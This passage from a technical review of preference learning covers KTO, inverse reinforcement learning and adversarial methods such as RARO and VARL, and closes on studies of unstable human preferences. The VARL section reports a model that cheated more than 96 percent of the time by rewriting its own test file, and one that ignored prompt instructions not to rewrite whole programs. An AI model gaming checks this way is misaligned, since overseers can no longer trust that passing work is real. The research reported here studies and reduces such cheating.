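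It is less clear that adjusting β is the best use of such a judge. On the large dataset, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82 percent of pairs, while only 25 percent of the simulated labels were right. A developer with those figures might discard the annotators' labels and train on the judge's verdicts instead. The main comparisons are with fixed and random values of β, so they don't show which approach would work better. Real annotators might also fall for biases less often than the simulated ones, or in ways that are harder to recognize.

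Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They respond that they do so only where psychologists have repeatedly found that people choose less rationally. This defense is persuasive for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer. It would be much weaker if a model overruled annotators for preferring a warm answer to a brisk one.

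### A loss function from prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) borrows from research on human error but doesn't estimate anyone's errors. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth, and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues used this idea to train language models on single answers marked good or bad, so the answers don't have to be compared in pairs.

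As in DPO, the implicit reward for an answer is r = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). The reference point z is the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. Leaving out a scale factor, the value of an answer is

**v = λ₁ · σ(r − z) if it is marked good, and v = λ₂ · σ(z − r) if it is marked bad**

Training maximizes the average value. Developers can use the two weights to compensate for having many more labels of one kind.

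KTO's curve is flat at both ends, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect. If an answer marked good has a reward 5 below the reference point, KTO pushes it up with a strength of 0.007 when the weight is 1. In the DPO loss, the strength is 0.99 when a label contradicts a reward gap of 5. KTO works somewhat like the 2017 system's assumption that 10 percent of answers are random, which also reduced the influence of surprising labels. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, cites the original KTO experiments as evidence that the method tolerates noisy preference data.

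Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO did as well as or better than methods trained on pairs. They suggest that losses of this type succeed partly because they reflect human biases. The flat ends of the loss curve offer a simpler explanation, because they would help with noisy labels even if they had nothing to do with psychology. If the two weights are equal, the curve also treats gains and losses alike, which leaves out loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. Researchers do use KTO, and *MR-Align* (2025), for example, adapts it to make reasoning models more factual. KTO is a partial exception to the verdict of "dropped", since its loss came from a theory of human error but doesn't model a particular annotator's mistakes.

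### Is noise the wrong picture?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to modeling human choices as a utility plus noise. They argue that people deviate from maximizing utility in systematic ways, for instance when the wording of a question changes their answer, and that a list of known biases will always be incomplete. Their deeper objection is that people choose for reasons, using concepts such as honesty or kindness, and a single number for each option leaves those reasons out.

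Suppose a grieving user asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved her father, and an annotator compares a candid answer with a comforting one. The annotator is torn, and over many such cases she chooses each kind about half the time. Under the Boltzmann model, this means the answers are equally good, so a clear improvement to the candid one should make her choose it more often. But she may remain just as torn, because the improvement doesn't settle how to weigh candor against comfort. The model would then imply that the improvement had no value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives that allow unranked options, along with models in which people make good use of limited time and attention.

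A practical reason to use simple models is that richer ones have often done worse. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment that trained a network to generate human feedback directly, without assuming an underlying utility. The network performed worse than a version of Bradley–Terry. They also report a theoretical result from inverse reinforcement learning that the Boltzmann model was robust to a range of wrong assumptions about people, while a model of perfect choice was not robust to any. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β could approximate many systematic biases well enough to improve reward learning.

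A specific theory of human error can also mislead more than a vague one. Shah and colleagues imagine a program that attributes the graduate student's lateness to a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The program might then conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

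## Why is inverse reinforcement learning nearly absent from language-model training?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what an agent values from its behavior. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), Ng and Russell wanted to use it to explain how people and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward to pursue. The second use seems to suit chatbots well, since nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and developers have large collections of good answers to learn from.

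### One behavior, many rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the analyst has a policy, or records of someone's behavior, and looks for a reward that would make that policy or behavior optimal. The analyst usually also knows how each action changes the state of the environment.

If the reward depends only on the state, the observed policy is optimal when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes them in terms of costs. In terms of rewards they become

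**(P\* − P_a) · (I − γP\*)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0 for every action a**

R lists the reward in each state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. P\* holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a holds those for action a. Multiplying R by (I − γP\*)⁻¹ gives the long-run value of each state. The inequality means that no other action would lead, on average, to states of higher value.

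Any constant reward, such as zero in every state, satisfies all of these inequalities, because it makes every action optimal. For example, a driver who takes the toll road every morning may want to save time, or she may have no preference among routes.

Analysts can rule out constant rewards by decree, but many others fit equally well. Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of them. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward

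**r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)**

leads to the same behavior as r, where s′ is the state that follows. Suppose a driver crosses a bridge on her way to the office, and ignore discounting. Let h be 10 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else. Driving to the bridge now earns 10 extra points and leaving it costs 10, so every complete route has the same total as before.

The two rewards lead to different recommendations once the roads change. If the police close the bridge and turn cars away before they reach it, a navigation program that uses r′ still awards 10 points for setting off toward the bridge and never subtracts them, so it may send the driver there every morning.

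Researchers have to add assumptions to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behavior. Ng and Russell looked for the one under which that behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each state, such as zero for a reader who gives up on a serialized novel. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can perform about as well as the expert it imitates, judged by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward.

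### Maximum entropy and Rust's model

The most influential answer to the ambiguity came from Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 and 2010. They described behavior by features, such as miles driven on highways, and required the policy to collect the same average total of each feature as the demonstrators did. Many policies meet this requirement, so they chose the most random one, which assumes the least beyond the data. The result is

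**π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)) / Σ e^(Q(s,b)), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ log Σ e^(Q(s′,b)) ]**

Both sums run over the available actions b. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and that value is the same log-sum used to measure a commuter's gain from a new train line.

Suppose a driver reaches a fork where all rewards are zero. The left road goes straight to her destination, and the right road splits into two that also lead there. The right road has a value of log 2, or 0.69, so under the formula she turns right two thirds of the time and takes each of the three routes equally often. If the two right-hand routes are almost identical, this is the red-bus/blue-bus problem again.

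John Rust had arrived at the same equations in 1987, in a study of when a bus company replaces its engines. He extended McFadden's logit to decisions with later consequences. In his model, the manager makes the best choice every time, but his reward for each action includes a shock ε(a) that only he can see, so his choices look random to an economist. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the two models match under these conditions:

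- the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1, shifted to have mean zero;
- maximum-entropy IRL gives randomness a weight of 1;
- both models use the same reward, transitions and discount factor.

The two models then assign the same probability to every choice, so no record of past behavior can distinguish them. But Rust attributes the randomness in choices to factors the economist can't see, while in IRL it comes from a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about such a bonus.

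They also describe the two fields as independent in origin, which makes maximum-entropy IRL a strong candidate for the "reinvented" category. They list at least one later rediscovery of Rust's approach, a 2024 paper that derived the same policy from Gumbel shocks.

### Is RLHF already IRL?

Some researchers would dispute that IRL is nearly absent. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, count both RLHF and DPO as IRL because both infer people's objectives from their feedback. By this definition, nearly every chatbot trained on comparisons has been trained with IRL.

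Mathematically, RLHF and DPO partly resemble inverse reinforcement learning. If the starting model gave every answer the same probability, RLHF's penalty for drifting from it would amount to a bonus for randomness, up to a constant, and the best policy would have the maximum-entropy form. DPO also works backward from a policy to the reward that would make it optimal, which is an inverse problem.

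Other researchers distinguish inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from RLHF by the data each uses. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define IRL as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behavior. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call RLHF related but different, because it learns from pairs that people have compared, while IRL learns from demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. Sun and van der Schaar make the same distinction in a table of problem settings, which lists RLHF and DPO under preference-based reinforcement learning and IRL in a separate row. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) instead treats IRL as a special case of preference learning in which the evidence is behavior.

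The broad definition is useful for comparing theories, because neither kind of data fully determines the reward. It is less useful for describing what laboratories do, because it groups two kinds of data that they collect and use differently. IRL here means inferring a reward from demonstrations, and in that sense it counts as dropped. Published recipes for large models use demonstrations, often hundreds of thousands of them, but they train the model to imitate the demonstrations and don't appear to infer a reward from them.

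### How much imitation already captures

A language model's state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and its action is the next token. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the transition is known and involves no chance, because the new token is simply added to the end. Without discounting, the maximum-entropy formula then reduces to a choice among complete answers:

**π(y|x) = e^(r(x,y)) / Σ e^(r(x,y′))**

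Here r(x, y) is the total reward for answer y to prompt x, and the sum covers every possible answer. This is McFadden's multinomial logit with an enormous list of options.

If the reward can be any function, a developer can fit the demonstrations as well as possible by setting r(x, y) = log π(y|x), where π is a model trained to imitate them. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. Suppose the imitation model answers Ramaphosa 60 percent of the time and Zuma 40 percent. The rewards are then log 0.6 and log 0.4, or −0.51 and −0.92. With the usual weight on randomness, the best policy for these rewards gives the two answers in the same proportions. Training on the inferred reward therefore reproduces the model the developer started with.

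IRL can still differ from imitation if the analyst restricts the reward or trains in a way that links each token to later ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues worked out the difference for IQ-Learn, a method that does without a separate reward network. Their version minimizes, for each token a in the demonstrations,

**loss = −log π(a|s) + λ · ( v(s) + log π(a|s) − γ · v(s′) )²**

The first term is the ordinary loss for next-token prediction, and it is the whole loss when λ = 0. The second is a temporal-difference regularizer, where v(s) is the value of the text so far and v(s′) is its value after the new token. The expression in parentheses is the implicit reward the model assigns to the token, so the penalty discourages large implicit rewards and ties each prediction to the next.

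The values need no second network. A language model gives each candidate token a number, called a logit, which it then converts to a probability, and v is the log of the sum of the logits' exponentials. With two candidates whose logits are 2 and 0, v(s) is 2.13 and the first candidate has a probability of 88 percent. The ordinary loss for that token is 0.13. If the next position has a value of 1.5, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 − 1.5)², or 0.025. Raising both logits by 1 leaves the probabilities and the ordinary loss unchanged but increases the penalty to 0.225. IRL thus constrains the overall level of the logits, which imitation leaves unconstrained. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the added term gave equal or better results and more varied answers, so imitation captures much of what IRL offers, but not all.

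A separate reward is also less useful when transitions are fixed. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk and then lost the use of two legs. A policy trained only to imitate failed completely, while a reward inferred by IRL let the robot learn a new way to crawl. Chatbots don't face such changes, because adding a token works the same way for every prompt. The argument is weaker for AI agents that run code or search the web, since they can't know in advance what a command or a search will return.

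Robotics researchers had another reason to go beyond imitation. A robot that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation that no demonstration covered and make more mistakes there. Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 result in which the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. If an imitator errs once in a thousand steps in familiar situations, the bound over 100 steps is about 10 mistakes, ignoring a constant. If an expert can say what to do in the situations the imitator actually reaches, the bound falls to about 0.1.

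Language models also drift away from their training text as they write. In principle IRL can help, because it trains the model on its own output. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that this improved task performance only slightly. They explain that a model can't delete a token it has already written, so it can't return exactly to the text a demonstrator would have produced. RLHF, which comes later in the pipeline, also trains the model on its own answers, so it already provides some of this benefit.

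### The cost of the inner loop

In its original form, maximum-entropy IRL is slow because it solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem for every reward it tries. The program guesses a reward, works out how someone with that reward would behave, and compares the resulting feature totals with the demonstrators'. It then adjusts the reward and repeats the process. Rust's estimation method has the same two nested loops.

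The exact calculation requires a list of every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token texts and 125 trillion three-token texts. A developer would instead have to approximate each solution with a training run, so a thousand reward updates would take a thousand runs. In RLHF, the annotators' labels don't depend on the reward model's current guess, so developers can finish the reward model first and then train the policy once.

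This was a good reason to avoid IRL in 2019, but researchers had already found ways to shorten or avoid the inner loop. In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller estimated choice probabilities directly from the data, so they did not have to solve the whole problem again for each new guess. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method, runs the inner loop for only a few steps between reward updates. Wulfmeier and colleagues' version of IQ-Learn has no inner loop and can train on a fixed set of demonstrations. On the smallest model they timed, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for ordinary imitation. On the largest, it took 1,355 milliseconds, about 31 percent more than imitation, which a laboratory could accept if it expected a clear benefit.

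IRL has also worked at scale outside language. Google researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL. The problem suited IRL unusually well because drivers supply demonstrations by driving, and the inferred reward has to work for trips that nobody in the data has made.

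### What a demonstration leaves out

Writing answers is harder than comparing them, and Sun and van der Schaar call it prohibitively expensive to ask users for ideal responses at scale. This helps explain why comparisons became popular, but not why developers rarely infer rewards from the demonstrations they already have.

More importantly, a demonstration doesn't include a worse answer, as a comparison does. When an annotator is asked who South Africa's president is and prefers "Cyril Ramaphosa" to "Jacob Zuma", the record contains both a correct answer and a mistake. When she writes "Cyril Ramaphosa" herself, the record doesn't show whether she would object more to "Jacob Zuma" or to a correct answer with three paragraphs of history. IRL handles this by assuming that she considered the alternatives and found them worse on average. That assumption is reasonable for a driver who knows three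 ways to work, but much less so for a writer who produced one answer without considering billions of others, some of which she might have liked better.

Adversarial methods find their bad examples automatically. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published in 2016, a network called the discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own output, and the model learns to fool it. If training succeeds, the discriminator's estimate that an output came from the demonstrators is

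**D = p_demo / (p_demo + p_model)**

where the p's are the probabilities that the demonstrators and the model would produce it. Nothing in this formula refers to quality. Any difference between the two sources affects D, including differences of style.

Suppose 95 percent of the demonstrators' answers are correct and 10 percent open with "Great question!", while 80 percent of the model's answers are correct and 90 percent open that way. Suppose also that the two traits are independent and that the score is log(p_demo / p_model), which increases with D. A wrong answer without the greeting scores log(0.05/0.20) + log(0.9/0.1), or 0.81. A correct answer with the greeting scores log(0.95/0.80) + log(0.1/0.9), or −2.03. At first, the model therefore gains more by dropping the greeting than by getting its facts right. The greeting stops mattering once the model has dropped it, but other habits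 may take its place, and the score stops favoring some answers over others only when the model's answers are indistinguishable from the demonstrators'.

These invented figures illustrate a risk, not a measured failure. Annotators can favor a style too, but a developer can tell them to ignore greetings, whereas the discriminator is trained only to tell the sources apart. Adversarial training is also unstable. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start GAIL from a model already trained by imitation, and still found it very hard to stabilize on Google's PaLM 2.

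The last difference is in how good the model can become. Training a model to match the demonstrators' feature totals, or to fool a discriminator, makes the demonstrators' level the target. Training on comparisons sets no such limit, because an annotator who couldn't write a good sonnet can still choose the better of two, and the model can then improve on the winner. Sun and van der Schaar give this as a reason to collect preferences, and they argue similarly for rewards in mathematics, where a model can discover reasoning that no demonstration contained.

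IRL could also produce a policy that outperforms its demonstrators if their mistakes were random. Suppose they choose the correct one of two answers 75 percent of the time. The inferred reward gap is log 3, and a policy trained on that reward with a quarter of the usual weight on randomness would choose the correct answer 98.8 percent of the time. A developer can get the same result without inferring a reward by raising each of the imitating model's answer probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling. Developers already do something close to this, token by token, when they lower a chatbot's temperature. If most demonstrators make the same mistake, both methods make it more common.

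## What have recent attempts to learn rewards from demonstrations found?

Models that reason before they answer have given researchers a new motive to try inverse reinforcement learning. Expert demonstrations often contain an answer but not the thinking behind it. A model could reach that answer through a vast number of chains of reasoning, and exact imitation would have to sum the answer's probability over all of them. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) argue that this sum is impractical and that a learned reward avoids it. The reward scores only the answer, and reinforcement learning finds reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers.

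Most of the recent attempts use the adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as GAIL does. They reward the model when a critic, called the discriminator in GAIL, classifies the model's answer as the expert's.

### Early experiments with text

Researchers were training text generators against critics by 2017, and a 2021 system adapted GAIL to language. When Wulfmeier and colleagues tried GAIL on Google's T5 models in 2024, output length became a problem. GAIL scores every token, and a language model controls when its output ends, so it can raise its total score by stopping immediately if the scores are negative or by continuing to write if they are positive. For example, if every token scored 0.1, a 50-token summary would total 5 and a rambling 200-token one would total 20. In tests on news summaries, the model often wrote up to the maximum length and its summaries got worse.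 Adding the ordinary imitation loss helped.

Their version of IQ-Learn, which has no critic, was easier to train. They used it to fine-tune T5 and a small PaLM 2 model on tasks that included summaries, grade-school math and translation. The gains over plain imitation were small. In English-to-German translation with PaLM 2, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 32.3 to 34.6. IQ-Learn's outputs were also more varied, which could help when annotators later compare them, though the study didn't test this. On the smallest sets of news summaries, plain imitation got worse as training went on, but IQ-Learn did not.

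Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the inferred reward tracked quality. For summaries of Reddit posts, its rank correlation with a standard measure of overlap with the reference summary was 0.64. For math, its correlation with getting the right answer was only 0.17. They suspect the math correlation is low because only the final number is graded, so most of a solution doesn't affect the result.

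### Training a model against its own critic

Cai and colleagues presented their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. One language model serves as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reads a question and writes 16 answers, reasoning separately before each one. As the critic, it reads the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers. It reasons about the two answers, then either identifies one as the expert's or declares a tie.

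On math problems, the critic earns a reward of 1 for correctly identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for a mistake. It therefore earns more on average by calling a tie when it is less than 55 percent sure which answer is the expert's. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

The tie option matters most when the policy is doing well. If the critic has to choose between two equally good answers, it can only guess, so the policy gets 1 or 0 at random. Allowing a tie gives the policy a consistent 0.6 in these cases.

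The policy might also find a kind of answer that the critic wrongly scores highly, stop giving it once the critic learns to score it lower, and return to it after the critic forgets. Half of the critic's comparisons therefore come from a replay buffer, which stores all the policy's earlier answers. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and training eventually collapsed.

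Removing any one component lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a collection of varied math problems. The full method scored 41.3 percent, and the reduced versions scored between 35.4 and 39.4 percent. The smallest drop came from using separate networks for the two roles and could be due to chance, since each score had a standard deviation of 1.9.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate critic that can score each token of the reasoning. If the critic gives a token a probability D of belonging to good reasoning, the token's reward is

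**v = log D − log(1 − D)**

A token with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.2, and one with D = 0.2 gets −1.4. These rewards could show the model exactly where it went wrong, but the method averages them into one number per answer before it trains the policy. Scoring every token also made training unstable. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, one 7-billion-parameter model reached 38.4 percent with a score for every token, compared with 85.8 percent when the critic scored only the end of each answer.

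The token scores are more useful for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. The fall came within one token of the error in 48 to 66 percent of cases, compared with about 12 percent by chance. Their best figure is 86.1 percent, but it uses scores for blocks of 15 tokens and accepts a fall within seven tokens of the error, which would happen by chance 56 percent of the time. The test also favored the method, because the planted errors were changed operators or numbers, and the critic had trained on the same kinds of corruption.

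Both methods produce a critic that the developer can use to choose among finished answers. With RARO's critic, a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8 to 68.4 percent. Fanconi and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat picking at random in 26 of 27 settings.

### How much comes from an answer key?

Cai and colleagues report gains over the best method without a verifier of 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 in poetry. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published poem on the same theme.

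| Task | Model size (parameters) | Best rival without a verifier (%) | RARO (%) | Training on a verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3 billion | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 5.9 | 25.0 | Not possible |

Training on a verifier did better than RARO wherever a verifier could be used. RARO achieved 94 percent of verifier training's improvement over the untrained model on Countdown, and 55 to 60 percent on DeepMath. RARO also needed more training steps than verifier training on Countdown, and each step took 15 percent longer on Countdown and 32 percent longer on DeepMath.

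The imitation baseline was weak. DeepMath comes with worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues discarded them and trained the imitation model on the answers alone. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 42.3 percent, lower than the same model's 44.2 percent without this training. The experiment therefore can't show how RARO would compare with imitation of full solutions.

With the solutions discarded, the demonstration for a DeepMath problem, its "expert answer", is just the correct final answer, which a verifier would also check against. A critic given both this answer and the model's can learn to declare a tie when they match. RARO therefore replaces the checking program but still needs the answer key. That would be valuable where correct answers can be worded in too many ways for a program to match, but it achieves less than learning correctness from good examples would.

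Fanconi and colleagues also rely on an answer key. Their critic's positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the expert's final answer. Its negative examples are the model's other solutions and corrupted copies of the expert's. If the expert's answers are right, this matching checks correctness, although the researchers call the method verifier-free. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56 percent on GSM8K with the matching rule and 31 percent without it.

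They compared their method with imitation on three datasets and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The version that scores only the end of each answer beat imitation in seven of the nine combinations. On GSM8K it won by 14 to 16 points. On medical questions and a broad test of science, law and business, its wins were at most 1.7 points, within the margin of error. A verifier did better in all nine combinations.

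A critic without reference answers seems to learn mostly style. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs, using only a critic that judged, one fix at a time, whether a person had written it. The model learned to make small edits, as programmers do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. The researchers point out that the size of an edit is visible in the fix, while its correctness is only implicit. RARO's results fit this explanation. When its critic judged each DeepMath answer alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.9 percent, close to the 35.7 percent achieved by imitation.

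Countdown is easier because the critic can do the arithmetic itself, which may be why RARO came closest to the verifier there.

### Adding a critic to an automatic check

If critics are good at style and automatic checks are good at correctness, a developer can use both. Damani and colleagues do this in a method called VARL, whose reward is

**R = C · D**

C is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the critic's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. Only answers that pass get a reward, and the reward is higher for those that resemble the demonstrations.

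In bug fixing, this raised the share of working fixes from 50 to 65 percent and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone also produced working code, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions in its prompt not to.

For short stories, another language model's preference replaced the automatic check. The win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 percent, with GPT-5.5 as the final judge. Training on the judge alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. The critic read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length, and story lengths swung up and down during training.

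The largest effect came in a version of Countdown where the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by rewriting the test. When Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that was rewarded only for passing the test, it cheated more than 96 percent of the time. A penalty for drifting from the imitation model, the usual safeguard in RLHF, didn't prevent this at either of the strengths they tried. They explain that the penalty works token by token, and a doctored test file can reuse most of the same tokens. With VARL, cheating fell to 1 percent, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20 to 60 percent.

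Multiplying the two rewards matters here. Suppose the critic gives honest answers a D of 0.6 and cheating ones 0.05, and the model solves a fifth of the puzzles honestly, as it did at the start. Adding the rewards would give an honest attempt 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 on average and a cheating one 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. Multiplying them would give the honest attempt 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the cheating one 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. In the experiments, adding worked much worse than multiplying on this task, though the two did about equally well on bug fixing.

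Ten percent of the demonstrations also contained cheating. GAIL's formula for an ideal critic implies that cheating lowers the model's reward only while the model cheats more often than its demonstrators. That would hold its cheating rate near 10 percent of passing answers. The measured rate was much lower, so either the real critic differed from the ideal one or the model had stopped trying to cheat. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent cheating, and it would presumably do little if most of the demonstrators cheated.

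### Experts, judges and scale

Many of the "experts" in these experiments are language models. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions for RARO, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote those for VARL. Language models also wrote the demonstrations in two of the three datasets that Fanconi and colleagues used, though doctors checked the quality of the medical ones. Training on such data is a form of distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output.

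GAD, a 2025 method, openly uses a critic for this purpose, training a student on a proprietary model's answers without access to that model's internal probabilities. Damani and colleagues list GAD among methods that work without a verifier, whereas Fanconi and colleagues describe adversarial distillation as adding the critic's reward to a verifier's. Distillation suits a developer who is catching up or shrinking a large model. A laboratory training its most capable model has no stronger one to copy, so it would have to depend on human experts.

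The evidence on creative writing also depends on model judges. GPT-5 wrote the prompts for RARO's poems and judged the results, and it still picked the published poem three times out of four. In the VARL experiment, the judge slightly preferred a model whose ominous stories had drifted far from human ones, which shows the danger of relying on such judges. A test with human readers would be more convincing.

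Stability also remains a problem. While RARO trained on poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic kept rising and falling, even as the poems improved overall. Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it.

The largest models in any of these experiments had about 8 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues list larger ones as future work. With evidence only from models of this size, inverse reinforcement learning still counts as one of the dropped ideas.

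## Did the old warnings about unstable preferences hold for annotators?

Every method discussed so far assumes that people have preferences before a researcher questions or observes them. Lambert and colleagues list this among the assumptions RLHF inherited, along with the belief that any preference can be measured. By the early 1970s, psychologists had found that people often work out what they want while answering, and that the way someone asks can change the answer. Recent tests on annotators have found similar instability, especially where a question has no obvious answer, but they don't show how much it harms a trained model.

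### The warnings

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning, and the other had the bigger prize. The students chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Many who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

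Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safer bet offers a 90 percent chance of $4 and the riskier one a 30 percent chance of $12. Each is worth $3.60 on average. A student chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. If she traded at those prices, someone could sell her the riskier bet for $5, exchange it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3.50. She would be left with neither bet and $1.50 less than she started with.

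Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversal to how people set prices. A bidder starts from the prize and adjusts downward to allow for the odds, so the prize dominates the price. A choice between two bets has no natural starting point, and the prize matters less. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

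Wording can have a similar effect. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other students read a version that described the same programs by the number of deaths, and only 22 percent of them chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die.

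Fischhoff asked in the title of a 1991 paper on eliciting values whether there was "anything in there". He contrasted the view that people have a ready answer to any question about their values with the view that they hold a few basic values and must work out the rest. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argued that people often construct their preferences as they answer. Theories of rational choice assume that people will rank options in the same order when asked in two equivalent ways. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if the rankings differ.

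Political scientists had found a more extreme case. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, published in 1964, in which Converse asked people the same political questions months apart. On several issues the two sets of answers were barely related, which suggests that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

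### How elicitors responded

*Measuring Labile Values* (*labile* means easily changed) warns that when people's values are poorly formed, an interviewer can introduce random errors, systematic errors or overly extreme judgments. It suggests there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the interviewer admits to helping the person form her values.

Decision analysts already had some of the tools for handling conflicting answers. They could ask a person about the same trade-off in two ways, show her where her answers conflicted and let her revise them. The Air Force pilots' safety scales had a similar check. An analyst who noticed the conflict between the student's two prices would point it out, and the student might decide that $5 was too much.

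Economists who estimated the value of wetlands or clean water had less contact with the people they questioned, because they relied on surveys that asked what people would pay. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic list some of the complaints about these surveys, including that they capture intentions instead of behavior and leave out important information. Fischhoff (2005) calls the debates over the method acrimonious.

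An annotator is in much the same position as a survey respondent. She usually sees each pair of answers once, and nobody tells her if she prefers brief answers one day and long ones another. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset contains both ratings of single answers and rankings of pairs, so it would allow a test like Lichtenstein and Slovic's. An annotator who rated one answer higher but ranked the other first would have reversed her preference.

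### Scoring the same thing twice

Most preference datasets can't show whether annotators contradict themselves, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that can. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers out of 100, and some scored the same answer more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and a few of the prompts were near-paraphrases of others.

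Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 closely matched pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. But in about half of those 136 pairs the two answers were different, so they may have deserved different scores. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

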